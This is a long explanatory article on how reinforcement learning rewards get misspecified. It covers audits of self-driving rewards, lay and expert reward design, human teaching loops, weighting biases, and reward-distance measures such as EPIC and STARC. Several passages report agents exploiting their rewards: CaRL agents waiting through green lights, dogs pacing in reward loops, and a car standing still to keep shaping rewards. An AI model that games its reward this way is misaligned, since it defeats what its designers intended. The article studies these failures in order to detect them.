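|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | 0.8 | 0.835 | 5 | 20 m | 0.11 km |
| LeTS-Drive | −31.4 | 0.962 | 25 | 40 m | 1.02 km |

As a human baseline, Knox and colleagues took the police-reported collision rate for US drivers aged 16 to 17, the worst age group, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for legally drunk drivers of that age. The multiplier comes from research on blood alcohol and crashes. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. LeTS-Drive came closest, but its reward would still favour driving over staying parked for a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as the estimate for drunk teenagers. Seven of the others have no indifference point, because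 they rank even a guaranteed crash above staying parked.

The comparison with human drivers is rough because police reports miss minor collisions and both driving tasks are short stretches around a single junction or curve, where each kilometre is more dangerous than on an open road. The LeTS-Drive result also depends heavily on speed, because its collision penalty grows with the square of the speed. Knox and colleagues used the task's average speed, about 1.35 metres per second, which is walking pace. At 10 metres per second, the penalty would be 100,500 and the indifference point would rise to about 45 km per collision. That would still allow more than 40 times as many crashes as the estimate for the drunk teenager.

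The time limit, which probably exists to keep training short, also affects how safe driving must be to score better than staying parked. In the intersection task, a parked car loses 0.01 points per step until the limit, which Knox and colleagues took as 20 seconds. The same paper used a limit of 60 seconds when other vehicles were hidden from view. With that limit and the other figures unchanged, staying parked would score −3, and driving would be worthwhile with fewer than two successful crossings per crash, less than half the number needed at 20 seconds.

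### The eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for any reward function, including the ranking and indifference tests. They treat failing any of the first five as an error and failing any of the last three as a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
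| 2. Mismatched ranking | A pair of trajectories in an order that people would reject | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Undesired risk tolerance | An indifference point that accepts too much risk | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained agents that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases, one milder one |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but do not affect the reward | 10 of 10 |
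| 6. Redundant attributes | The same outcome counted twice, such as car damage under both collisions and repair costs | Not counted |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Tuning the reward until the agent behaves well | 8 of 8 whose authors described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 |

Some of these results involve judgment. Whether a reward has missing attributes depends on which attributes it should include, and Knox and colleagues call their own application of that check highly subjective. Whether part of a reward is shaping or a genuine goal can also depend on local law. One reward encouraged keeping to the right-hand lane, which some US states require of drivers who are not overtaking.

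Most of the shaping was less ambiguous. Designers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or keeping the steering wheel straight. These behaviours usually accompany good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Eight of the ten papers examined closely used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or offered a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping, and only two acknowledged that they were using shaping. Five of the eight did not report the return their agents earned. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether an agent that often crashes has learned badly or has learned what the reward encourages.

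Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error explains the lack of catastrophic loopholes, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles for points will change the reward. Watching agents is a poor way to find the other errors, though, because a car can drive acceptably in testing even if its reward function ranks a crash above staying parked.

Loopholes can also remain after a reward function is tuned. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) studied the reward function of Roach, a popular reinforcement learning planner for CARLA. The car earns reward at every step for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in CARLA stay red for long periods and green for short ones, so some agents learned to wait through the green and collect easy rewards during the next red. In many training runs, the agents eventually stopped doing this, but the finished agents still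 slowed down when approaching green lights.

To confirm a suspected loophole, Knox and colleagues advise editing the trajectory as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, then comparing the returns of the two versions. Here, the edited version would be the same drive, but with the car moving off on green. If waiting at the green light scores higher, the reward function is misspecified and more training will not help.

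### Would a harsher penalty stop the agent from driving?

One argument for small crash penalties is that they help the agent learn. An untrained agent crashes almost whenever it moves, so under a severe penalty its best option at its current skill is to stand still. It may then settle on doing so and never collect the experience it needs to improve. On this view, the penalties in the driving papers are training aids and do not indicate how much risk is acceptable.

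Knox and colleagues reply that designers can deal with this problem in other ways, such as starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well or adding explicit, carefully designed shaping. They also point out that the right training penalty depends on the agent's skill, whereas the definition of the task should not change as the agent improves. A penalty small enough to keep a beginner moving is too small for a competent driver. They propose setting the true penalty from the risk people accept in the real world, then starting training with a smaller penalty and raising it gradually to the true value, so that the agent ends up optimising the intended reward without shaping. They left testing this to future work.

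The reply is right about what a reward function is for. If the only reward on record is a training aid, nothing states how much risk the finished car may take. Whether the gradual method works on a realistic driving task is an empirical question, and designers still keep the penalty low. Jaeger and colleagues use this reward at each step:

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RC is the percentage of the route covered during the step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward for lesser faults such as speeding, and stays at 1 if the car commits none. A collision ends the drive and subtracts T = 1 from the reward. T is kept small so that, early in training, the agent is not penalised for starting to drive.

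A complete route is worth 100 points. A car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car earns 0, so this reward also fails the ranking test. Its optimal policy is still the intended one, because only a complete drive without faults earns all 100 points. The corridor reward was similar in that its optimal policy went straight to the goal, but it misordered the worse routes. The benchmark's own metric has a similar problem. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with each infraction, so a car that crashes on the way scores higher than one that never sets off, which scores 0.

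After 300 million training steps, the agent trained with the simple reward reached a driving score of 64 out of 100, compared with 22 for Roach. A lenient crash penalty therefore doesn't prevent good driving in a simulator. But Roach's reward differs in many other ways, so the comparison does not show how a stricter penalty, or one that rises during training, would have affected driving.

The experiments also show that an agent can get stuck standing still for other reasons. When Jaeger and colleagues increased the experience the algorithm processed in each update from 256 steps to 1,024, the score under Roach's reward fell from 34 to 2. On many routes the car did not drive, because it was earning good shaping rewards for its position and orientation, which a stationary car can keep perfect.

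### Driving rewards since the audit

Later reviews describe many of the same problems. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the driving rewards they examined add up their terms, often without weights, and that nine leave out comfort. None adapts to the driving context, such as weather or region. The most common safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, which penalizes a slow bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Their sample includes at least five of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, so their review is only partly independent evidence.

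*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still describes a weighted sum as the typical form of reward. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that the safety terms in earlier work are too simple for real roads, and proposes one based on formal models of safe driving. Neither paper is an audit, and nobody appears to have repeated the eight checks on a new sample of driving rewards in 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown how common these errors are in current work. The *CaRL* reward does show that the ranking error still occurs.

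The labour involved may be one obstacle to checking driving rewards. Abouelazm and colleagues found no method other than these checks for validating the rewards, but they consider the checks hard to carry out by hand, because driving is too complex to look for every bad behaviour a reward might encourage. They suggest building on software that generates dangerous traffic situations automatically. The crash-versus-parked test can still be done by hand, since it takes a few lines of arithmetic.

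### The same tests for other tasks

Knox later addressed reward design in general in a 2024 workshop paper with James MacGlashan, *How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives*, and in a lecture that spring with nearly the same title. In the lecture, he defines a reward function as perfectly aligned if it ranks outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, exactly as the stakeholder does. This definition doesn't involve learning, so a designer can test a reward function before choosing an algorithm. Knox says the most powerful method he knows of is to search for pairs of trajectories that the reward function and the stakeholder rank differently.

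To apply the indifference test to another task, a designer needs a safe default and a risky alternative with two possible outcomes. Knox and colleagues give the example of a video game in which the player can finish a level now or stay to collect more points, at the risk of running out of time and dying. The designer can calculate the chance of death at which both choices have equal expected return under the reward function, then ask whether a sensible player would take that gamble.

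The lecture also covers changes to rewards that look harmless but alter the ranking. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number preserves the ranking. Adding the same number to every step's reward preserves it only if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, but a crash can end a drive early. Clipping, which forces every reward into a fixed range before learning, can undo a careful choice of penalty. Suppose a designer gives −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving, and the training software clips rewards to between −1 and 1. The collision penalty becomes −1, so if a parked car earns 0, the agent does better on average by driving if more than half of trips succeed.

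Knox recommends choosing rewards whose return has a plain meaning. For example, if a board game gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning. Designers can then add shaping as a separate term and plot the true and shaped returns side by side to see whether the agent is improving at the task or only at collecting shaping rewards.

These tests work best for finding a reward's worst mistakes. A reward that passes may still misorder thousands of pairs that nobody thought to check. For example, the intersection reward correctly ranks the crash below the parked car, but under it, one crash for every five successful crossings is still acceptable. When two candidate rewards fail on the same pair, the test doesn't help a designer choose between them. That requires a graded score of agreement across many trajectories, such as the Trajectory Alignment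 Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues later introduced.

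## How people without technical training specify rewards

The designers of the driving rewards and the participants in the Hungry Thirsty study all had training in reinforcement learning, but most stakeholders have none. Researchers have generally assumed that lay people would write reward functions badly and find it easier to state a goal. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested that assumption in *Goals vs. Rewards* by asking people to specify the same tasks both as goals and as reward functions.

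### Goals and rewards for the same task

In this study, a goal is a list of facts that must be true when the agent stops. A reward is a grid of numbers, one for each pairing of a fact with an action. The agent earns the number when it takes that action while that fact is true, and if several facts are true at once, their numbers add up. In one example, the robot earns 50 points for ending the task while holding a suitcase.

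A reward should be able to express anything that a goal can. Rani and colleagues propose awarding points for each goal fact that is true when the agent ends the task, and nothing otherwise, with discounting to encourage the agent to finish sooner. This can still go wrong because the points are added together, so an agent that has achieved one of two goal facts can collect half the points by stopping. If the other fact takes ten more steps and the discount factor γ is 0.9, waiting for both is worth only 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70, times as much as stopping now. The agent will achieve the second fact only if γ is above about 0.93.

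The participants worked on three simulated tasks:

- **Navigation.** A robot picks up a suitcase and drops it off elsewhere in a small workspace.
- **Pick and place.** A robot stacks blocks into a particular arrangement.
- **Self-driving.** A battery-powered car picks up a passenger, drops them off and charges when it needs to.

Each task had six or seven facts and four or five actions, so a reward grid had at least 24 cells. The main study had 15 participants, recruited online. They watched a video of the agent doing a task and then wrote a goal or a reward that would produce the same behaviour. Everyone used both formats on all three tasks, which gave 45 goals and 45 rewards.

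Rani and colleagues scored the two formats by different rules. They counted a goal as correct if it included every fact on the correct list and any extra facts were true at the end of the video. For a reward, they used value iteration to find the agent's best behaviour and counted the reward as correct if that behaviour matched the video.

| Study | Participants | Specifications per format | Correct rewards | Correct goals |
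|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 45 | 47% | 18% |
| Videos that mark when a fact stops being true | 5 | 15 | 67% | 73% |
| Navigation only, with points for facts regardless of the action | 15 | 15 | 67% | 67% |

In the main study, most of the wrong goals included facts that were true along the way but not at the end. For example, a participant might include the fact that the robot is holding the suitcase, even though the robot later puts it down, so no final state can satisfy the goal. The first follow-up added animations that showed facts becoming false, and far more of the goals were correct.

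Participants still preferred goals, and 13 of the 15 in the main study found them easier to specify. Specifying rewards took 149 seconds on average, compared with 82 for goals. In one of the six parts of a standard workload questionnaire, participants rated mental demand on a 20-point scale, giving rewards 12.7 and goals 9.4. They also rated their own performance at 10.2 with rewards and 14.2 with goals. If a high rating means success, as their other answers suggest, they felt more successful with goals even though they made more mistakes with them.

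Reading a reward was much easier than writing one. Another 15 people saw a finished specification and chose which of three videos showed the behavior it would produce. They were right 91% of the time for rewards and 93% for goals.

### What the success rates show

Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts are "not as bad at specifying reward functions as is generally assumed". The results count against the idea that goals are much easier to get right than rewards. They are weaker evidence that non-experts are good at writing rewards. More than half of the rewards in the main study and a third of those in each follow-up were wrong, even though participants had just watched a video showing exactly what the agent should do.

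The scoring also favoured rewards over goals. Four of the 21 correct rewards in the main study were underspecified: the behaviour in the video earned the maximum, but so did others, so a trained agent might do something else. These rewards still counted as correct, although an incomplete goal counted as wrong. Counting them as wrong lowers the success rate from 47% to 38%. Under the paper's formal definition, even a reward of zero everywhere is correct for any behaviour, because every behaviour is then optimal.

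The follow-ups are too small to establish that the two formats are equally hard. In the navigation follow-up, 10 of 15 people wrote correct rewards, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 85%. The other follow-up is even less precise because its 15 rewards came from only five people. The share of correct rewards was higher without actions (67%) than with them (47%), although Rani and colleagues infer from the navigation follow-up that attaching points to actions had helped participants write rewards. The share of correct goals also rose, from 18% to 67%, even though the paper describes a change only to the reward format. Navigation may be easier than the other two tasks, or the new participants may have been better at it.

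Five of the 15 participants in the main study had taken a course in AI, and three described their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert.

In the main study, 53% of the rewards were wrong, and 53% of the experts who worked on Hungry Thirsty also wrote a wrong reward. The match is a coincidence, and only a study that gave both groups the same task and scoring could show how they compare. The experts' rewards had to work in 12 layouts of a world with random thirst, while a lay participant's reward had to reproduce one behaviour from one starting point in a world with no randomness. The expert figure is a share of people, but the lay figure is a share of specifications, of which each participant gave three. The experts set only four numbers and could train agents to test them, but their bonus favoured fast learning.

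### Rewards as praise

Rani and colleagues acknowledge that the agents in their tasks could not get stuck in loops, a problem that people often create accidentally when they reward an agent step by step. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked people to train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. A path led from the bottom-left corner up the side and along the top to a house in the top-right corner. The other four tiles were garden, which the dogs had to avoid. In the first experiment, 39 people saw every possible move, each made by a different dog, and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

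A dog can walk up the path, turn off just before the house and return to the start through the garden. Four of the six moves in this loop look right (three along the path and one out of the garden) and two look wrong. Participants' feedback for the loop added up to +1.20 on average. A dog that maximises reward with γ = 0.99 could repeat the loop for ever and get a return of roughly 20, whereas entering the house gives a reward of at most 1, after which the rewards stop.

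The participants also judged which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would accept. By those judgments, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop a dog would want to repeat. About two in five rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. A similar number rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could earn treats by pacing up and down.

In a later experiment, 180 people trained dogs controlled by learning algorithms over ten simulated days. Some of the algorithms treated feedback as evidence of which moves the teacher considered correct, and these dogs learned the task. Other algorithms maximised reward, and their dogs learned to stay on the path but did not reliably go into the house. The participants kept rewarding the intermediate steps even when a dog was exploiting those rewards. By contrast, a simulated teacher that punished mistakes and saved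 its reward for the house could train every kind of dog.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to communicate. A teacher says "good dog" to tell the dog that it made the right move, and doesn't expect it to collect as much praise as it can. Another explanation is that people fail to add up the rewards, as with the experts who scored each state separately. Under either explanation, a reward-maximising agent behaves in ways the teacher didn't intend. People's persistence with the same rewards fits both explanations. So do their judgments about scolding and praise, because someone can know that a dog would accept a certain mixture of the two without noticing that a loop provides it.

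In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), Knox and Stone found the same problem with people who trained agents by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more reward than punishment, including some whose agents were performing badly. In a new experiment, 42 people taught a simulated robot to find its way through a small maze. Knox and Stone modeled each trainer's rewards, and 35 of the 42 models contained a loop whose rewards added up to more than zero.

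The discount factor determines whether such a loop does harm. With γ = 0, an agent considers only the reward for its next action, so it follows the trainer's judgment at each step. In the maze, agents did best with γ = 0 and got worse as γ rose towards 1. Key presses that guide single actions well can therefore still be a bad reward function for an agent that adds them up over time.

An agent with a very low γ learns only what to do at each step, so the trainer has to teach every step. Knox and Stone also tried sending the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal, so that it could keep earning reward. Agents with γ = 0.99 then learned well. When they blocked the usual route after training, 9 of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99 still found the goal, compared with only two of the successful agents at all other values of γ. This change worked less reliably when the agent planned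 mainly around its current position, as it would have to in a larger world. The agent favored places it already knew, because people had rewarded it there, and tended not to explore.

### False beliefs about the agent

Someone who adds up rewards perfectly can still write the wrong reward if they misunderstand what the agent can do or what its actions lead to. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The robot can do nothing more after pressing either. A supervisor who wants the safe state but has mixed up the switches rewards the robot for pressing the wrong one. The reward would produce the safe state if the switches worked as the supervisor believes.

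Mechergui and Sreedharan separate three things that a reward function combines: what the person expects to happen, how they think the task works and how it really works. The expectations are limits on how often the agent visits certain states, such as never entering one room and at least sometimes reaching another. A reward satisfies the person if every policy they think it could produce would meet these expectations in the world as they imagine it. The reward is misspecified if a policy that is optimal in the real world violates any of them.

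It can be proved that in some cases no reward function will both satisfy the person and work in reality. Suppose a supervisor is wrong about which of two switches is safe for a robot to use. The supervisor will accept only rewards that favour the switch they believe is safe, and all of these lead the robot to the unsafe state. Looking for a person's "true" reward function can therefore be futile, because any reward they would endorse will fail.

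However, the proof depends on the paper's notation, in which a reward depends only on the current state and the action, so the supervisor can reward only pressing a switch. If the reward can also depend on the next state, giving 1 point for reaching the safe state works whichever switch leads there. This supports the textbook advice to reward outcomes and leave the method to the agent.

Rewarding outcomes does not help when a person wrongly believes an outcome is impossible. Someone who thinks a robot cannot climb onto the table will not penalise it for doing so, and a language model that writes the reward from that person's description may omit the penalty too.

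Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the agent ask about such gaps. Their algorithm uses the person's reward and model of the task to work out which states every optimal policy would visit and which states no optimal policy would visit. The states always visited may include the person's goals, and those never visited may include things the person wants to avoid. If the agent cannot reach all of the former and avoid all of the latter in the real task, it asks about the states in conflict. In simulated grid worlds of up to 144 cells, the average number of questions ranged from about 1 to 14.

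These tests used a simulated person. The algorithm knew exactly what this person believed and received correct answers. The results show that a few well-chosen questions could repair a mismatch, but not how often stakeholders hold false beliefs of this kind or whether a practitioner could discover them.

### Weights that ignore the range

A practitioner could avoid asking for points altogether and ask instead how important each goal is. Many reward functions are weighted sums, so the answers could serve as the weights. Decision analysts have used this method for decades to help people choose between jobs, cars or policies. They score each option on several attributes, usually from 0 for the worst available to 1 for the best, and combine the scores:

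value = k₁ × score₁ + k₂ × score₂ + …

Each weight k must reflect the distance between the worst and best values of its attribute. If that distance shrinks to a quarter, the weight should also shrink to a quarter relative to the other weights, because going from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) is now a much smaller improvement.

People adjust their weights far too little when the range of an attribute changes. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) tested this in two experiments in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, and Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, describes the adjustment they found as negligible. Later researchers measured the adjustment with an index that is 0 when people don't adjust their weights at all and 1 when they adjust them fully. In experiments by von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute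 Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, the index ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

The wording of the question makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of asking. The index of range sensitivity was 0.12 when people rated the importance of each attribute, and 0.62 when they judged how much it would matter for each attribute to go from its worst value to its best. It was between 0.63 and 0.78 when they stated how much of one attribute they would give up for another. However, these trade-off questions had their own bias, as people put more weight on the most important attribute than they did with the other two methods.

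Monat uses a choice between three cars, priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, to show what can go wrong when weights aren't adjusted to the range of each attribute. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. When every attribute is rescaled from 0 to 10, the cheapest car scores 7.0. The most expensive scores 3.0 (Monat's paper prints 0.3, an arithmetic error), although it is the best on everything else and costs only $200 more. With weights properly adjusted to the ranges, the most expensive car wins by 8.2 to 1.8.

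The same thing can happen to a reward function whose features run from 0 to 1. Suppose a taxi company considers delay twice as important as energy use when delays vary by up to 60 minutes and energy use by up to 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh). The practitioner then moves to a simulator with shorter trips, where delays vary by up to 15 minutes, and rescales the delay feature so that it still runs from 0 to 1.

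| Delay range | Weight on delay | Weight on energy | Delay that counts as much as 1 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3 minutes |
| 15 minutes, weights adjusted | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3 minutes |
| 15 minutes, weights unchanged | 2/3 | 1/3 | 45 seconds |

If the company still says that delay is twice as important, each minute now counts four times as much against energy as before. Suppose a route is one minute slower but saves half a kilowatt-hour. That saving is worth a minute and a half of delay by the company's original standard, so the taxi should take the route. The taxi does not take it, because the saving is worth less than 23 seconds of delay under the unadjusted reward.

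The practitioner can avoid this error by fixing the units and asking how many minutes of delay are worth one kilowatt-hour. Monat instead recommends scales that run from the worst to the best values the person can imagine, regardless of which options are available, so that their ordinary sense of importance still applies.

### Goals split into parts

Weights also depend on how finely someone divides the goals. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives described by three, four, five or six attributes in total. The objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight, and this held for several ways of asking.

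One explanation is that people start by giving every item on a list equal weight and then adjust too little (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007, *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*). Suppose a taxi passenger's real weights are 0.6 for safety, 0.2 for punctuality and 0.2 for comfort, and the passenger moves only halfway from equal weights to these. The practitioner can list comfort as one item or split it into braking, steering and noise.

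| | Real weight | Comfort as one item | Comfort as three items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Punctuality | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Comfort in total | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

The passenger still cares three times as much about safety as about comfort, but with the longer list the reward function gives them equal weight. A goal may get more terms in a reward function just because it is easy to measure in several ways, and this bias would inflate its total weight.

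It is less certain how many individuals show the bias. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, reanalysed data from earlier experiments and argued that averages over large groups do not describe individual behaviour. Averaging the weights of people who disagree tends to produce nearly equal weights, which favour whichever goal is split into the most items. A practitioner working with one stakeholder could check for the bias by asking for the weights twice, once with the goal whole and once with it split.

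None of these experiments on weights involved a reinforcement learning agent, so the size of either bias in reward design is unknown. Weber and colleagues found that splitting had somewhat less effect when they derived the weights from judgments of whole options (for an agent, trajectories) instead of separate attributes.

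## Comparing reward functions when the true reward is known

Many experiments on reward errors use simulated tasks for which the researchers already know the true reward function. They can therefore measure the error in a candidate reward, whether a person, a learning algorithm or a language model produced it. They usually want to predict regret, the performance lost by optimising the wrong reward. They calculate it by finding the best policy for each reward, scoring both policies with the true reward, and subtracting the candidate policy's score from the other.

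### Why subtraction misleads

A simple way to compare two reward functions is to sum the squared differences between their values at each step. Suppose the true reward function penalizes an agent in a corridor 0.01 per step until it reaches the goal, and two candidate reward functions replace that penalty with other values.

| | Reward per step | Difference from the truth | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
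| True reward | −0.01 | 0 | Walk straight to the goal |
| Candidate A | −1 | 0.99 | Walk straight to the goal |
| Candidate B | +0.01 | 0.02 | Stay away from the goal for ever |

Measured by subtraction, B is about 50 times closer to the true reward than A is, although A ranks every policy correctly and B ranks them all backwards. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this can happen with almost any reward function. Multiplying a reward function by a large enough positive number moves it arbitrarily far from the original without changing any preference. Multiplying it by a small enough positive number brings it arbitrarily close to its own negative, which reverses every preference.

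### Changes that leave the order of policies alone

A useful distance has to ignore differences that don't affect behaviour. There are three kinds:

- **Positive scaling.** Multiplying every reward by the same positive number.
- **Potential-based shaping.** Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step, as in the football example.
- **Redistribution over next states.** Moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

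As an example of redistribution, suppose a taxi that drives up to a junction finds the light green half the time and red otherwise. One reward function gives 2 for green and 0 for red, and another does the reverse. Driving to the junction gives an average reward of 1 under both functions, so each policy's expected return is the same under both.

Skalse and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem showing that this list is complete. In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of the three changes turns one into the other. Two such reward functions can still rank single trajectories differently. For example, a drive that meets a green light ranks above an otherwise identical drive that meets a red one under one of the two taxi rewards and below it under the other, which would matter to a passenger.

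A reward distance is computed by converting each reward function to a canonical form and comparing the results. The canonical form is the same for all reward functions that differ only in ways that don't matter, similar to how 6/8 and 9/12 both reduce to 3/4.

### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced what they believe is the first method for measuring the distance between reward functions without training a policy. They called it the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. Its canonical form removes potential-based shaping:

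C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E means an average, A is a random action, and S and S′ are independently drawn random states. The formula corrects the reward for a step using the average reward for leaving s′, the average reward for leaving s, and the overall average.

The football player shows how the shaping cancels. Keep the earlier potentials, 1 for holding the ball and 0 otherwise, and let γ be 0.9. If shaping is the only reward, touching the ball earns 0.9, letting go earns −1, keeping hold earns −0.1 and carrying on without the ball earns 0. With both states equally likely, the average reward is 0.45 for steps that start without the ball, −0.55 for steps that start with it, and −0.05 overall. The canonical reward for touching the ball is then

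0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.55) − 0.45 − 0.9 × (−0.05) = 0.

The other three steps also come to 0, as they should, because shaping by itself expresses no preference between policies.

EPIC then takes a sample of steps, called the coverage distribution, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards across it:

D_EPIC = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Positive scaling doesn't change correlation, so in the corridor, candidate A is at distance 0 from the true reward and candidate B is at distance 1.

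EPIC works for tasks that end only if the goal is treated as a state where the agent stays forever and earns 0, because the theory assumes tasks that never end. EPIC ignores any constant added to the reward at every step, so if the sample leaves out that state, EPIC will miss a per-step bonus that makes the agent put off finishing.

Gleave and colleagues proved an upper limit on regret:

regret ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × D_EPIC / (1 − γ)

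‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward, and K depends on the coverage distribution. If the sample contains some step a tenth as often as one of the two optimal policies takes it, K must be at least 10. The limit holds even in environments with different transition dynamics, as long as the sample covers the steps the optimal policies take there.

The theorem's limit on regret is numerically loose. If every reward is either 1 or −1, regret can't exceed 2 / (1 − γ) anyway, so the theorem adds information only when the distance is below 1 / (8K). For a grid of nine cells with four actions, sampling all conceivable steps equally can require a K of up to 9 × 9 × 4 = 324, which makes the threshold about 0.0004. The theorem does show that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but for larger distances the evidence has to come from experiments.

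Gleave and colleagues ran an experiment in a simulated maze. They measured how far several reward functions were from the true reward, trained new agents on each function, and scored the agents with the true reward. Agents trained on the true reward scored −5.2.

| Reward function | EPIC distance, random driving | EPIC distance, random and expert driving | Score of trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
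| Learned from numerical labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Among the four learned rewards, those farther from the true reward had worse scores. Gleave and colleagues designed a fifth reward, Mirage, to make the method fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where it is higher than at the goal. An agent moving at random rarely reaches that spot, so Mirage looked like the best of the five when the sample came from such an agent. Adding an expert's movements to the sample revealed the error. A designer who doesn't know where the error is would need luck to choose a sample that reveals it.

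### DARD and impossible steps

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it evaluates the reward for steps that can't happen, such as a household robot jumping from one room to another. This does little harm when the reward is a handwritten formula, but a learned reward function hasn't been trained on such steps, so its output for them is more or less arbitrary.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replaced the random states with states that a model of the environment predicts. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, DARD, uses

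C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC. Only the last term can still involve an impossible step, since S″ need not be reachable from S′.

One test of DARD used a simulated robot arm and two learned rewards, one learned from numerical labels and the other from preferences. Agents trained on the label-based reward scored 82.3 on the true reward, and those trained on the preference-based reward scored 32.8. EPIC placed the preference-based reward slightly closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182. DARD ranked the two correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference-based reward and 0.050 for the label-based one, but that gap is too small to show that agents trained on the preference-based reward would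 score less than half as much.

DARD also depends on the environment behaving in deployment as the model predicts. It works poorly when neighbouring steps earn almost the same reward, as when a robot moves in tiny time steps and earns slightly more as it nears its goal. Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a limit on regret. Skalse and colleagues show that DARD can be above zero for two reward functions that order all policies identically, because its last term still includes impossible steps.

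### STARC and two-sided guarantees

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances whose canonical forms remove redistribution as well as shaping. One of them is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

S′ is now the state that action a leads to from s, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution, and the two V terms cancel shaping. The method then scales each canonical reward to a standard size and measures the distance between them. This distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

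Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance limits regret from both sides. Suppose an agent moves from one policy to another that the candidate reward rates at least as highly. The loss under the true reward is then at most

U × (best possible return − worst possible return) × distance.

There is also always a pair of policies for which the loss is at least L times the same product. U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment and the version of STARC but not on the two rewards. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions. Without values for U and L, a distance of 0.1 can't be converted into a percentage of performance.

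EPIC has neither guarantee in this form, because its limit grows with the size of the rewards and ignores the range of returns an agent can achieve. Skalse and colleagues prove this, roughly, by taking two reward functions that disagree about everything the agent can do and adding the same enormous rewards for impossible steps to both. The correlation between them approaches 1 and the EPIC distance approaches 0, yet optimising one gives the worst possible result under the other. Gleave and colleagues' theorem still holds, but ‖R‖ is now so large that the theorem no longer rules out any outcome.

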